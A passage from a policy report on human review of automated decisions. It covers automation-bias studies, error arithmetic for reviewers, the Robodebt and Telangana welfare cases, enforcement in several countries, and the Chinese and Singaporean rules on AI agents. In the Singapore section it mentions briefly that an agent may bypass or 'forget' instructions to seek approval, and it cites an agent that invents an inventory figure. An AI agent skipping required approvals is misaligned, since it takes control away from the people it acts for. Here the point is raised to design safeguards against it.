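*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a later review, suggests a possible explanation. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks and earn more by working fast. All four that found no automation bias had used specialists on tasks that suited their expertise. Nadia's clerk has a specialist's job but, like the Mechanical Turk workers,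 has an incentive to hurry.

### Experiments on reviewers

Inaccurate AI predictions can still mislead specialists. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians, who diagnosed hospital patients in written cases and chose their treatments. Their accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. When the system withheld its unreliable predictions and told the clinicians it had done so, accuracy recovered to 64%. The margins of error overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

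The clinicians also missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments when the system withheld its prediction than when they had no AI. Perhaps some of them took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A bank that hid doubtful scores from its clerks could not assume that they would judge applicants as they would without the model.

In an online experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 66% of participants chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human adviser when they had to hand over the decision completely. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation. But their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate, and they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was especially poor. Adding a human reviewer could therefore increase trust in an organisation's system while making its decisions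 worse. Sele and Chugunova expect this trade-off to vary with the software's reliability, the reviewer's expertise and whether the reviewer can see the inputs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The effect of extra work is a good reason for a bank to require the same amount of writing whether a clerk confirms a refusal or overrides it.

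Reviewers may do better if they commit to a view before seeing the software's recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification and then received AI advice. The rate of automation bias, defined as abandoning a first answer for a wrong recommendation, was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are fairly low, but the test did not cover errors that people miss because the software gives no warning. Green also cites evidence that making a preliminary decision improves results.

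Explanations may be more useful than Green's evidence suggested. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in a simulated parole task. The study measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, an imperfect measure because a careful person should agree with good advice.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe, and little of it concerns loan officers. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examined what influences human reviewers in consumer lending and noted that researchers know little about how such arrangements work in practice. Lawmakers in Brazil, India or Kenya therefore have good reason to test reviewers locally before relying on them.

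### A reviewer with 200 files a day

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 refusals a day from a model, of which 10 (5%) are wrong and 190 are correct. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 144 seconds for each file. The result of the review depends on the *detection rate*, the share of wrong refusals the reviewer corrects, and the *wrongful override rate*, the share of correct refusals the reviewer reverses.

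| Detection rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 20% | 2% | 2 | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| 50% | 2% | 5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 80% | 2% | 8 | 3.8 | 5.8 |

Without a reviewer there would be ten errors, so review increases the number of errors in two of the five rows. With detection rate *d* and wrongful override rate *w*, the number of errors after review is 10(1 − *d*) + 190*w*. This is below ten only if *d* is more than 19 times *w*, because there are 19 correct refusals for every wrong one. A reviewer who wrongly reverses 2% of correct refusals must catch more than 38% of the wrong ones to reduce the number of errors.

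The reviewer's task gets harder as the model improves. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, there are two errors among 200 files. The reviewer in the third row would correct one of them and introduce almost four new ones, leaving about five.

But counting errors equally can be misleading. If a wrongly refused loan does three times as much harm as a wrongly granted one, even the reviewer in the fourth row is worth having, because correcting five wrong refusals prevents more harm than 9.5 bad loans cause. A lender and an applicant will probably disagree about that ratio.

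The bank could also give the reviewer fewer files. Suppose it can identify 40 files, such as those of applicants with several accounts, that contain six of the ten errors. The reviewer then has 12 minutes for each. If the extra time raises detection to 80% with 2% wrongful overrides, about 5.9 errors remain. That is nearly as few as in the last row, even though nobody opens the other 160 files. The applicants whose files are not reviewed would still need a way to ask for a review.

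### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had human reviewers, but they came too late and could correct only one debt at a time. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the scheme checked for overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Averaging a year's income over fortnights fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits in the second half. The average assigns her 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits.

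Before the scheme, a compliance officer handled every case. The officer asked for payslips and, if those were not enough, usually wrote to the employer, according to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. The rules allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every other way to find the actual income. Officers could investigate about 20,000 cases a year, while the online system introduced in 2016 sent about 20,000 letters a week.

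The new system reached that volume by making recipients do the fact-finding. They had to find and enter pay records going back up to six financial years, although nobody had warned them to keep their payslips. Some never received the letters because the department had an old address. If someone did not respond in time, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, which found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

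Officials had evidence of the problem before the launch. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 internal analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. Government lawyers had also advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

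People could appeal to a tribunal, where a human reviewer had the authority to set a debt aside. According to figures given to a Senate committee and reported by YourLifeChoices, 450 people made a first appeal between July 2016 and March 2018. The tribunal decided 416 of these cases and set aside the debt in 141, or 34%. The reviewers therefore found many errors, but few people appealed. The scheme eventually raised debts against about 433,000 people.

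The tribunal's decisions also failed to change the system. The tribunal held its first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the results, as Justice Kyrou explained in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. An appeal would have made the cases public, but the government did not appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

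The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and criticised its fairness and usability. But Meers and colleagues, who worked in that office, wrote that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" when the department made the decision. That information was the averaged tax data, so the Ombudsman accepted the assumption that caused the errors.

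The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars and recovered about 751 million from some 381,000 people. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. In June 2026, the court approved 475 million dollars in compensation, on top of a 2021 settlement of about 112 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027.

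IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* sums up the message of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is true of an officer who collected payslips, but one who only approved debts calculated from the averaged data would have seen nothing wrong with most of them. The commission's recommendations included a clear path to review, better ways for front-line staff to report problems, and a body to audit automated decisions. The audit body is probably the most important of these, because it could act on a pattern across thousands of files.

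Green's proposal might have stopped the scheme earlier by forcing the department to publish its evidence, including the 2014 analysis. But officials who misled Cabinet might also have written a misleading public justification, so someone independent would have needed access to the test results.

### Samagra Vedika

Officials in the Indian state of Telangana could have corrected mistakes made by the Samagra Vedika software, but they often trusted its output. The software combines records from several government databases into a single profile of each person, which the state uses to decide who qualifies for benefits such as subsidised food.

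From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The state initially called everyone affected a fraudulent claimant. The investigation found that several thousand of them had been wrongly excluded because of faulty data and bad matches by Samagra Vedika. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* puts the number of people wrongly denied food at over 15,000. The number could be higher, since people who were not notified may not have known what to challenge.

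One of them was Bismillah Bee, a poor widow. Her late husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw, but the system wrongly matched him with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials accepted the match and left Bee to prove that she was entitled to food. They later admitted the error, then gave another reason for refusing her. She had waited more than seven years for her rations when the Reporters' Collective reported on her case.

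An official could have found this mistake without technical knowledge, since the two men had different names and Bee's neighbours presumably knew her husband had not owned a car. The officials did not check before the cancellation, and afterwards they gave more weight to the software than to Bee's account.

A public interest case over cards cancelled by an Indian state reached the Supreme Court of India in April 2022, after the state's High Court had dismissed it. The News Minute's *Should be cautious* reports that the state considered 17 parameters before cancelling the cards through a computer algorithm. The Supreme Court ordered the state to verify all the cancelled cards in the field (Supreme Court of India, 2022). Chowdhury's *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (2022) reports that the judges thought the state should have done this before cancelling the cards.

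Checking each household first would have been laborious but feasible. If an official can visit 20 households a day, 1.86 million visits take 93,000 working days, or about nine months for 500 officials. The state could have kept supplying food in the meantime.

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior state official, defended the system in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. He said that it filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before, and that officials personally verified the cases of genuine applicants it had overlooked. But the 95% figure does not measure the harm to honest applicants. Software that stops 95 of 100 fraudulent applications might also stop none of 900 honest ones, or 90 of them.

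Outsiders had difficulty checking such claims. A private company developed the technology, and Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) argues that buying such systems from companies makes it harder for journalists and civil society to examine them. However, going back to the earlier in-person checks would have had its own problems. People considered them opaque and prone to corruption, according to the same South First report.

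### Accuracy or self-determination

In *The ADM moment* (November 2026), Kyoungsic Min, who leads the privacy association IAPP in South Korea, argues that AI laws and data protection laws require human involvement for different reasons. In Min's view, the case for oversight of the kind in the EU's AI Act rests on accuracy, so it weakens as software improves and stops being persuasive once AI is more accurate than people. Data protection rules on automated decisions rest on self-determination, roughly a person's say over how others use their data and make decisions about them, so better software does not weaken the case for them.

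The example of the 200 files supports the first half of this argument, because the same reviewer helped when the model was wrong 5% of the time and did harm when it was wrong 1% of the time. But a model can outperform people on average and still fail for a small group, such as caterers with two business accounts. A reviewer who opens the bank statements has evidence the model lacked. That advantage ends once someone gives the model that evidence, so accuracy will justify human review in fewer and fewer cases.

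Software can accurately apply a rule that is unlawful. Robodebt's calculations could follow the tax data perfectly and still produce unlawful debts. People must choose the rule and check that it is lawful, however well the software applies it. This is a stronger argument for human control over a system's design than for having a clerk approve each result.

The self-determination argument has different weaknesses. Moving a decision from software to a clerk does not give the applicant much control, because the clerk applies the bank's policy. The applicant might gain more from seeing the reasons and correcting her data. In the argument's defense, a reviewer with the time and authority to listen does seem able to consider circumstances the policy did not foresee and answer for the response. But a reviewer who confirms the model's decision in six seconds gives the applicant no more say than the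 model did, so evidence about how reviewers behave matters even if the right to human review does not depend on accuracy.

Some people would also rather have the software decide. An applicant who expects an official to ask for a bribe may feel more in control if no official is involved. Green cites Aziz Huq's view that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, and Reuben Binns's view that individual justice needs human judgment where a decision involves ethics or context. These views are compatible if the right is limited to decisions that involve ethics or context.

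Human review may also harm people who don't request it. If human loan decisions become much less accurate than automated ones, requests for human review could raise the default rate and make loans more expensive for everyone. In a welfare office, each hearing could make other applicants wait longer.

A rule meant to improve accuracy should therefore require organisations to measure how often their reviewers make mistakes, and let them drop reviews that add more errors than they remove. If the aim is to protect self-determination, people should be able to ask for a hearing without first showing that the software was wrong, and to decline one. Self-determination is the stronger basis for a lasting right. Providing hearings may also cost less as software improves, because fewer people will want to challenge a decision.

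## What has been enforced

Brazil has the clearest public record of people enforcing a rule on automated decisions, mostly through lawsuits. In China, India, South Korea and Kenya, the best-known cases rest on other rules, such as those on official misconduct, data security or debt collection.

### Routes to enforcement

Nadia could start two of the five usual routes to enforcement herself. She could complain to a data protection authority, which might order the bank to act, or she could sue. Officials control the other three. The authority can open its own investigation, a financial supervisor can question the bank during an inspection, and a government can run a campaign in which it tells a whole industry to fix certain problems by a deadline.

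| Country | Open to the person affected | Open to officials | Known use on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Complaint, lawsuit | Investigation, sector supervision | Many lawsuits |
| China | Complaint, lawsuit | Investigation, sector supervision, campaigns | A campaign on platform algorithms |
| India | Lawsuit; complaint from May 2027 | Supervision of lenders; data protection inquiries from May 2027 | A Supreme Court order to check cancelled ration cards |
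| South Korea | Complaint, lawsuit | Investigation, sector supervision | No sanction publicly known |
| Kenya | Complaint, lawsuit | Investigation, supervision of lenders | Fines on digital lenders, but for other breaches |

### Brazil's lawsuits

For *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais*, Silva, Costa and colleagues (2026) collected 24,634 Brazilian court documents on data protection from October 2024 to October 2025. They used AI tools to help select 5,555 rulings that discussed the subject in some depth and cited a specific provision of the LGPD. The right to ask for a review of an automated decision appeared in 230 of these, more than any other individual right. The right to correct data came second, with 144.

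Many of the 230 rulings concern drivers and couriers locked out of an app, or people who have lost a social media or online shopping account. Another 94 concern credit. In the credit cases, courts often mention Article 20 but decide the dispute on other rights, such as access, correction or deletion. Complaints like Nadia's are fairly common in Brazilian courts, but they seldom lead to a ruling on what a review must include.

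In the leading case, decided in June 2024, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held that the information a platform uses to remove a driver is personal data, so the LGPD applies. The platform may suspend a driver without warning if there is a risk to passengers or to the platform. It must then give its reasons and let the driver respond and ask for a review. If it considers the driver's explanation and still finds a serious breach, it can make the removal permanent.

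The platforms' own contracts offer less. *O descredenciamento sumário de motoristas de aplicativo* (Velloso and Souza, 2025) quotes Uber terms that let drivers request a review "in certain cases". The driver can't work while waiting, and Uber decides the outcome at its sole discretion. The terms of 99, a rival app, let it suspend or remove a driver at its own discretion, without notice.

Lower courts still disagree about what a removed driver can obtain. According to Silva and colleagues, some hold that an automated block is unlawful if the driver had no chance to mount a defence or get a human review, and they order the platform to reopen the account and pay moral damages. Others refuse compensation unless the driver can prove that they first asked the platform for a review. In August 2025, a labour court that took the first view found that removing a driver without adequate reasons or a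 chance to respond was incompatible with Article 20. It also recognised the driver as an employee.

Article 20 doesn't require a human reviewer, so the courts that insist on one are going beyond its text. They may be relying on general ideas of fairness or on labour law. A removed driver in Brazil can sometimes get a judge to order the human review that Congress failed to restore.

A case from Minas Gerais is closer to Nadia's. A woman reserved a rental car online and received a confirmation, but at the counter the company turned her away because of an "internal data analysis", an explanation about as uninformative as Nadia's letter. When she asked what that meant, the company claimed that the LGPD prevented it from telling her. In September 2025, a judge rejected that argument, found that the company had broken the law, and awarded her moral damages, but the ruling came far too late for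 her trip.

### Brazil's regulator

The ANPD has become much busier. It received 3,413 complaints and petitions in the second half of 2024 and 4,956 in the first half of 2025, according to the lawyers Nunes, Sangoi and colleagues (2026). By November 2025, it had opened three times as many supervisory proceedings as in the whole of 2024. The government also made it a full regulatory agency in 2025 and authorised 200 new permanent posts.

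The right to review is not among the topics that the ANPD has disclosed. Its open sanction cases concern security incidents, children's data, and the use of sensitive data to profile people for advertising. The subjects of its wider inquiries include biometric data, generative AI, and data sharing to sell payroll loans. But these inquiries are confidential, so one of them could cover automated refusals without the public knowing.

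The ANPD considers the number of complaints on a topic when deciding what to investigate. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it works against people who don't know that software refused them. If they don't complain, their problem looks rare, and the agency has less reason to investigate it.

Sector regulators could fill part of this gap. Brazil's telecoms regulator put eight AI principles into a binding regulation in April 2025, according to TozziniFreire. The principles include fairness and explainability, but none expressly requires human review.

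### The Henan health codes

China's best-known case of officials facing punishment over an automated system began in April 2022, when four small banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors started travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. In June, many of them found that the health code on their phones had turned red.

The code was part of China's Covid controls and determined who could enter public places or use transport. A red code was meant for people who were infected or had been in close contact with an infected person. According to Sixth Tone, 1,317 depositors received one. Only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou, so about two-thirds were elsewhere when a local disease control system restricted their movements.

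The city's anti-corruption authority announced punishments on 22 June. Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) refers to five officials, while Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) counts four officials and a data company executive. According to Caixin, Feng Xianbin, a senior official in the city's political and legal affairs commission, decided to misuse the system. Sixth Tone reported that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones the following month.

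Xixin Wang, a law professor at Peking University, considers this the most notable case of public accountability for automated decisions in China. In Wang's account, only a few low-ranking officials were demoted, which left the impression that the PIPL was more or less powerless against the state.

The right to refuse would have been an awkward remedy anyway, because the harm came from people deciding to turn the codes red. A depositor at a station barrier would have struggled to know which rule to invoke, because the result looked like any other automated decision. An independent official with the power to correct a code the same day would have helped, as would a record of every manual change that someone outside the city government could inspect.

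### China's lawsuits and campaigns

According to Wang, nobody has yet sued the Chinese government over an automated decision, but people have sued companies under the PIPL. Several of the reported cases concern how companies collected or shared data. In one, a customer of a hotel group won about US$2,786 for economic loss, and an appeal court largely upheld the judgment (China Briefing's *China's PIPL in Action*). One of China's first guiding cases on data rights, which lower courts are expected to take into account, is more relevant to automated decisions. According to Mondaq, the court ruled against an education app that made users state their occupation and other profile details before they could log in, with no option to refuse. The ruling limits the data available for profiling, but it doesn't establish when a person can refuse a decision based on a profile.

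Procedure may also discourage claims. DataGuidance describes a ruling that people can sue over access to their data or its deletion only after the company has rejected their request. If courts treat Article 24 the same way, Nadia would first have to send the bank a refusal and wait for the bank to reject it. A person who goes straight to court could lose without a judge considering the decision, as in the Brazilian cases that drivers lost.

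Regulators can run enforcement campaigns without anyone suing. From November 2024 to February 2025, China's internet regulator and three other agencies ran a campaign against harmful platform algorithms. It targeted practices including manipulated rankings, higher prices for existing customers, and unsafe time limits for delivery app couriers. Companies had to inspect their own algorithms, and officials then checked the results.

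This may help a courier more than a right to refuse, because a longer time limit helps everyone on the app at once. A campaign is less useful to someone with an error in their own file. It is also temporary, and the government chooses its targets. A campaign is unlikely to protect people from officials who misuse a health code system run by the same state.

### India's empty board

India's Data Protection Board legally exists but has nobody to decide cases. The provisions creating it took effect on 13 November 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025). In May 2026, the electronics ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members. The appointments had still not been finalised on 14 November, according to a ministry official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

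In November 2026, the board began accepting applications from companies that want to manage people's data consents on their behalf, although no members had been named to review the applications (Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*). Members appointed in December would have about five months to hire staff and settle procedures before 13 May 2027, when the Act's main duties start and people can complain about inaccurate data.

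*India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) describes a growing body of case law that refers litigants to the board, even though it was not functioning. Someone with a strong claim could therefore wait months. The constitutional route has worked better against the state, where it led to the order to check cancelled ration cards in the field. Nadia would find it much harder to use against a private bank.

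The Reserve Bank could question her bank sooner. But it issued its final guidance on models only days ago, so inspectors have not had time to build a record of enforcing it.

### South Korea and Kenya

South Korea's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), has announced a record fine of 624.681 billion won on the online retailer Coupang for data breaches. In July 2026, it sanctioned three businesses for failing to put required security measures in place (PIPC (2026)).

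The maximum fine for the gravest breaches also rose from 3% to 10% of a company's revenue on 11 September 2026, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 「예방 중심 개인정보 관리체계 전환 계획」 발표* (2026). The higher limit applies to deliberate or grossly negligent breaches that a company repeats within three years or that harm at least 10 million people. A data leak can easily affect that many people, but a lender that ignores requests for review would more likely qualify by repeating the breach, so the PIPC would have to catch it more than once.

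The government has promised a grace period on fines under the AI Basic Act for at least a year from January 2026, to give companies time to adapt. A lender that fails to supervise its loan model therefore faces little financial risk for now. Even after the grace period ends, the maximum fine is only 30 million won, so publicity or an order to fix the system may matter more.

Kenya's data protection commissioner has acted against digital lenders, whose apps often approve or refuse loans without staff. In September 2023, for example, the commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, almost 3 million shillings for using contact details obtained from third parties to send people threatening messages about debts. People who receive such threats know that something is wrong and who sent them, but an applicant whom the same app refuses automatically may just assume that she didn't qualify.

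### Why the record is thin

Many borrowers probably don't challenge automated lending decisions because they don't know software was involved. A driver who is locked out of an app notices immediately, and drivers account for a large share of Brazil's cases. Brazilian borrowers sue too, but many of their cases begin with a score or negative entry they could see, whereas Nadia has only a letter that doesn't mention software.

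People are also less likely to sue over small losses. Suppose Nadia had an even chance of winning 400 for the weekend freeze, but suing would cost her 250 whether she won or lost. On average, she would lose 50. A driver who has lost a full-time income has far more reason to take the risk.

The rules' newness fully explains only some of the gaps. India's main duties and Australia's disclosure rule have yet to start, and Britain's new safeguards are less than a year old. But China's right to refuse is five years old. Brazil's experience suggests that litigation takes time to develop. The project that produced the 2026 survey analysed only 274 rulings in the LGPD's first year. It has since changed its methods, but the growth in the number analysed is still striking.

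A lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of compliance. The most favourable explanation is that organisations comply and settle complaints themselves. Some do, and Brazilian platforms have won cases by showing that they told the driver the reason and re-examined the file. However, the rental company in Minas Gerais refused to explain itself until a court intervened, and Britain's regulator has found uneven practice among organisations that claim to involve people in decisions.

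A lack of published cases doesn't always mean there have been none. Nobody can have been penalised under the Indian Act's main duties, because they don't apply yet. Wang's statement about lawsuits against the Chinese government is strong expert evidence, although Chinese courts don't publish every judgment. The public record doesn't show whether there have been cases in Brazil, where the ANPD keeps its inquiries confidential, or in South Korea, where a complaint to the PIPC about an automated decision might end without a published sanction.

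Better data could help distinguish between these explanations. If a lender started telling refused applicants that software had made the decision, and requests for review rose from 20 to 400 a month, the main obstacle would have been that applicants didn't know. If claims rose after a country let people sue as a group, the cost of suing alone would be the more likely explanation. An authority could also publish how many complaints it receives about automated decisions and how long they take to be handled. A long queue would point to a shortage of staff, while an empty one would suggest that people don't know they can complain or don't think it worthwhile.

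To test compliance, someone has to open files that nobody has complained about. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year. Two hundred people ask for a review, the lender reverses 40 refusals, and nobody sues. An inspector then re-examines 500 refusals chosen at random and finds 25 (5%) wrong, which suggests about 5,000 wrong refusals in the year. The lender has corrected at most 40 of them, and the other 4,960 or so applicants don't appear in any count of complaints or lawsuits.

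## How the rules divide decisions between users and AI agents

Data protection laws like Brazil's and Britain's are written for cases where an organisation makes one decision about one person. An AI agent may take hundreds of small actions to finish a task, and it often acts on behalf of the person who will bear the consequences. In 2026, China and Singapore each published a text on which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval, but neither text contains penalties.

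Suppose Nadia has her own AI agent to handle her catering paperwork. It reads her email, orders ingredients and pays suppliers. It then misreads an invoice and sends a payment of 90 to the wrong supplier. No organisation has made a decision about her, so she cannot request a review under Brazil's Article 20 or refuse a decision under China's Article 24. She needed a limit on what the agent could pay without asking her.

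Nadia's agent could also weaken the rights she does have. For example, South Korea's right to refuse automated decisions does not apply if the person has consented to them. If Nadia's agent ticks a consent box while applying for credit, the lender could argue that she consented, even though she never saw the terms.

Human review also comes too late for many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, because they can't be reversed the way a bank can reverse a loan refusal. An early mistake can also carry into later steps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which later steps use to order far too much stock.

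### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued their Implementation Opinions on agents. Point 6, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divides decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users should keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within what the user has authorised.

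The Opinions do not assign any particular decision to a class or explain how a user can have the final say over something the agent has already done. A user can move a meeting that the agent booked at the wrong time, but if the agent sends money to a stranger, the final say helps little unless the user had it before the transfer. Point 6 therefore makes most sense if actions that nobody can undo always belong in one of the first two classes.

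Point 6 is also of limited use to people affected by someone else's agent. When Nadia's bank runs the agent, the "user" is presumably the bank, so the bank would get the final say over freezing her credit line. She would have to rely on the data protection law instead. Point 6 would help her much more if the agent were her own.

Point 11 adds stricter treatment for "sensitive sectors and key industries". In these areas, the internet regulator and the sector's own regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. A recall could help Nadia even though she isn't the user, because it would stop a faulty agent from freezing other customers' accounts as well as hers. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

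The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, healthcare and government services to face much heavier requirements, which seems likely. But the Opinions also promote agents in these areas, including for credit approval and for "assisted administrative approval" in government offices. The word "assisted" suggests that an official still decides, although the Opinions do not state this.

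### The legal force of the Opinions

The official text of the Opinions has no starting date and no penalties, so it doesn't support the claim in some secondary sources that the Opinions are enforceable from 15 July 2026. Most of its points direct officials and companies to do further work. Point 5 calls for faster research into policies and regulations on agents, and point 6 calls for defining the boundaries between the three classes. Regulators have yet to decide which uses point 11 will permit. When reporters asked about next steps, an official from the internet regulator said the agencies would improve supporting policies and set up ways of working together. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), carried on the government's English website, calls the document "implementation guidelines".

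A different measure took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). Five government departments issued it in April to regulate AI services that imitate a human personality to provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). It would not cover the agent that froze Nadia's credit line, because that agent had no conversation with her.

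The two texts are easy to confuse because the July measure also affected products called agents. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that two popular AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, announced they would switch off their customised agent features by 15 July. It also reports that the measure excludes customer service bots and workplace assistants.

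So far, industry groups have done much of the visible follow-up to the Opinions, which encourage companies to write their own rules. In July, the China Internet Association released a pact on agents and personal information, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In August, the payment industry's association published a convention on payments by agents to guide members who manage accounts or process transactions, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a broader convention with eight measures, among them user protection and faster deployment of agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

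These pacts may produce workable rules sooner than a statute would, but the companies writing them also sell agents and have little reason to make approval burdensome. A Chinese bank that uses an agent must still obey the data protection law.

### Singapore's limits and checkpoints

Singapore launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

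IMDA recommends limiting an agent's powers before considering who should approve its actions. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space", what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to reach a goal. An agent that can read payment histories but can't change accounts has a small action-space, even if nobody checks its work. Nadia's bank could have avoided the freeze by not letting its agent change accounts.

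An organisation should give an agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, enforce limits through the surrounding system. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study of an open-source personal assistant, warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to seek approval. If the bank only tells its agent to ask before freezing an account, the agent might not ask. The bank can prevent this by having the account system reject every freeze that lacks a staff member's authorisation.

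The framework then describes four levels of human involvement:

- A person approves every action.
- A person approves significant steps and can take over at any time.
- A person approves only critical steps or deals with failures.
- The agent acts without approval, though people may audit its actions later.

IMDA adapted these levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay arguing that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A bank can therefore require a very capable agent to ask permission.

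IMDA recommends confirmation steps, which it calls checkpoints, for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own checkpoints, for instance by requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA considers automation bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable, especially if they have been reliable in the past. It recommends tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Such a record would have shown that Nadia's clerk spent six seconds on her loan.

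IMDA also suggests that systems deny an action by default when the people who should approve it are unreachable. This could have protected Nadia at 2 a.m. on a Saturday only if freezing her credit line had required approval. It didn't, because the line was below the bank's threshold of 5,000.

### Six actions under both texts

The Chinese Opinions do not place any of the following six actions in one of their three classes. Singapore's framework is clearer about some of them.

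| Action | China's Opinions | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | No answer on the class; the agent must stay within its authorisation | No general rule; approval if the agent strays outside its work |
| Sending an email | No answer | Approval, especially for messages outside the organisation |
| Paying a small bill | No answer on approval, though the Opinions promote agents for bill payment | No clear answer; payments need approval, but some examples allow a minimum amount |
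| Deleting records | No answer | Approval if the deletion is permanent; no clear answer if someone can restore the records |
| Rejecting a loan | No answer on who decides, though the Opinions promote agents for credit risk | Not named; probably approval, as a high-stakes decision |
| Freezing an account | No answer on who decides, though the Opinions promote agents for account security | Not named; probably approval, but the reason for the freeze matters |

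Singapore's IMDA treats read-only access as less risky than the power to edit. An agent with read-only access can't change a file, but it can still leak what it reads, such as a user's bank statements, particularly if it also has access to outside systems. Sensible read permissions would depend on what is in the file and where the agent can send it.

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should need approval. Elsewhere, it describes an agent that asks only before "making a payment above a predefined amount", but doesn't suggest an amount. A limit on each payment isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't limit the total. If Nadia lets her agent pay bills of up to 50 without asking, it could pay 30 bills of 40 in a month and spend 1,200. If she also sets a monthly cap of 300, the agent can pay seven of those bills, for a total of 280, but must ask before paying an eighth.

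Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses a similar cap for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director limits the total bank transfer and chooses which employee records the agent may use. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits.

Deletion is easier to manage. IMDA's OpenClaw case study recommends testing the agent by asking it to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting files. An organisation could reduce the number of approval requests by having its agents move files to a folder where people can recover them for 30 days. The agents would then need approval only for permanent deletion.

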